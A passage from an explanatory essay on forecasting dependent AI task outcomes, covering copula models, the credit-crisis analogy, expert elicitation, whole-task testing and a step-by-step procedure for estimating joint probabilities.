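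A *t-copula* avoids this by multiplying all the scores in a run by the same random number, so that in a few runs all of them tend to be extreme. With the same correlation and three degrees of freedom, a common setting for how widely that number varies, the figure levels off at 31%. If the copula links the strains on two safeguards that each fail 0.1% of the time, the safeguards fail together about six times as often as they would under the Gaussian copula. Years of ordinary data might not show which copula is right.

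Credit risk is the best-known case. In 2000 David Li proposed using a Gaussian copula to model when borrowers default, and banks and rating agencies widely used such models for securities backed by pools of loans. Banks sold these securities in layers. The junior layer lost money after the first few defaults, which made it close to an any-of total. The senior layer lost money only if a large share of borrowers defaulted, which made it more like an all-of total. The usual model used the same correlation for every pair of borrowers, but traders needed different correlations to match the market prices of different layers.

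When US house prices fell nationwide in the late 2000s, many homeowners defaulted at the same time, and some senior layers with the highest credit ratings lost money. The copula was only part of the cause. Analysts had based many of their default rates and correlations on years of rising house prices, so those figures would have been too low in any model. A forecaster who uses data from a few quiet years to estimate how AI safeguards fail could make the same mistake.

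Experts can answer questions about extremes directly. Werner and colleagues describe a Dutch study of how extreme rain affects roads and tunnels. Experts estimated how often rain in Rotterdam that lasted longer than 4 hours (the longest 5% of occasions) also exceeded 6 mm (the highest 5% of amounts). A comparable question for AI would be how often a second safeguard fails in the rare cases where the first one does. The answer would still be a conditional probability, so the usual difficulties with those would remain.

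### Testing the whole task

An AI model's success rate on a whole task already reflects any mistakes it repairs along the way and any correlation between the steps. Testing the whole task therefore avoids having to combine the steps, but it can take many attempts. If the chance of success is 4.5%, an evaluator needs about 65 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing even one success. If it is 0.3%, she needs about 1,000. Twenty failures in a row are compatible with any success rate up to about 14%. Even Hong and colleagues' eight-week biology trial produced too few successes at the whole sequence to measure the effect of AI precisely. There are also whole tasks that nobody should test, such as attacking a real hospital.

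The attempts also have to cover different tasks. Repeated runs of one model on one task tend to have the same outcome, so 65 runs of a single task provide much less information than one run of each of 65 varied tasks. A single success can also make a model look more dependable than it is. Zhao reports a finding by Merlet Echavarría that the tasks models have a 50% chance of completing four times out of four are about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than those they have a 50% chance of completing once.

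Testing today's AI, however many times, cannot directly show what next year's AI will do. If no current model can read engineering drawings, all ten tasks will fail in every test, whether the chance that a model will be able to read them within a year is 5% or 95%.

A forecaster can still use whole-task tests to choose a model of dependence. She can test an existing AI on the separate steps and on the whole task, then look for a model that reproduces both results. Wan and colleagues' benchmark allows this comparison, although its grading explains part of the gap between the step and whole-task results. She can also start an attempt halfway, from a correct intermediate state she has prepared. If the AI then completes the rest, the step she skipped was the only bottleneck. If it fails again soon afterwards, there is a second bottleneck. The dependence may change as AI improves, so the fitted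 model is one candidate among several.

### A procedure for forecasters

A forecaster could combine these methods as follows:

1. **Choose the kind of total.** Write down the event in question and decide whether it requires a count, all of the tasks, any of them, or some minimum number. Also write down which values would change the decision.
2. **Check the single forecasts.** Make sure that they all refer to the same date, the same AI and the same standard of success, and that no event appears twice. For an expected count, add up the probabilities and stop.
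3. **Calculate the bounds and the figure under independence.** If the whole range between the bounds leads to the same decision, no further work on dependence is necessary.
4. **Look for shared causes.** Ask several people separately what could make many of the tasks fail or succeed together. Forecast the most important cause, then each task with and without it, and check that the results average back to the original forecasts. Don't enter zero for a task unless it really is impossible without the cause.
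5. **Model the links that remain.** Settle the single probabilities before asking about dependence, because otherwise each expert's answers will rest on different ones. Ask in more than one way, and include at least one question that assumes two earlier successes. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* suggests, as a starting point for further research, a Gaussian copula when only correlations between pairs are known, a t-copula when extremes seem to coincide, and bounds when there is no good basis for either.
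6. **Compare the model with whole-task tests.** If it gets today's results wrong, correct it before using it for next year's.
7. **Vary the assumed dependence.** Change both its strength and its form, and report the range of totals next to the central figure.

The average error of 0.4 in the Alabama study gives a rough idea of how far to vary the strength of the correlation, although that study measured a different kind of correlation. With the beta-binomial model, lowering the correlation between the ten tasks from 0.43 to 0.03 reduces the chance that all ten succeed from 4.5% to 0.006% and increases the chance that at least one succeeds from 67% to 95%. Raising the correlation to 0.83 instead increases the chance that all ten succeed to 21% and reduces the chance that at least one succeeds to 40%.

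The company that would build its product if all ten tasks had at least a 5% chance of succeeding together can also check whether its decision depends on the form of the model. With a correlation of 0.43, the chance is below 5% in three of the four models, though only just in two of them, and 16% in the breakthrough model. Before deciding, the company should therefore find out whether a single advance could make all ten tasks possible at once.
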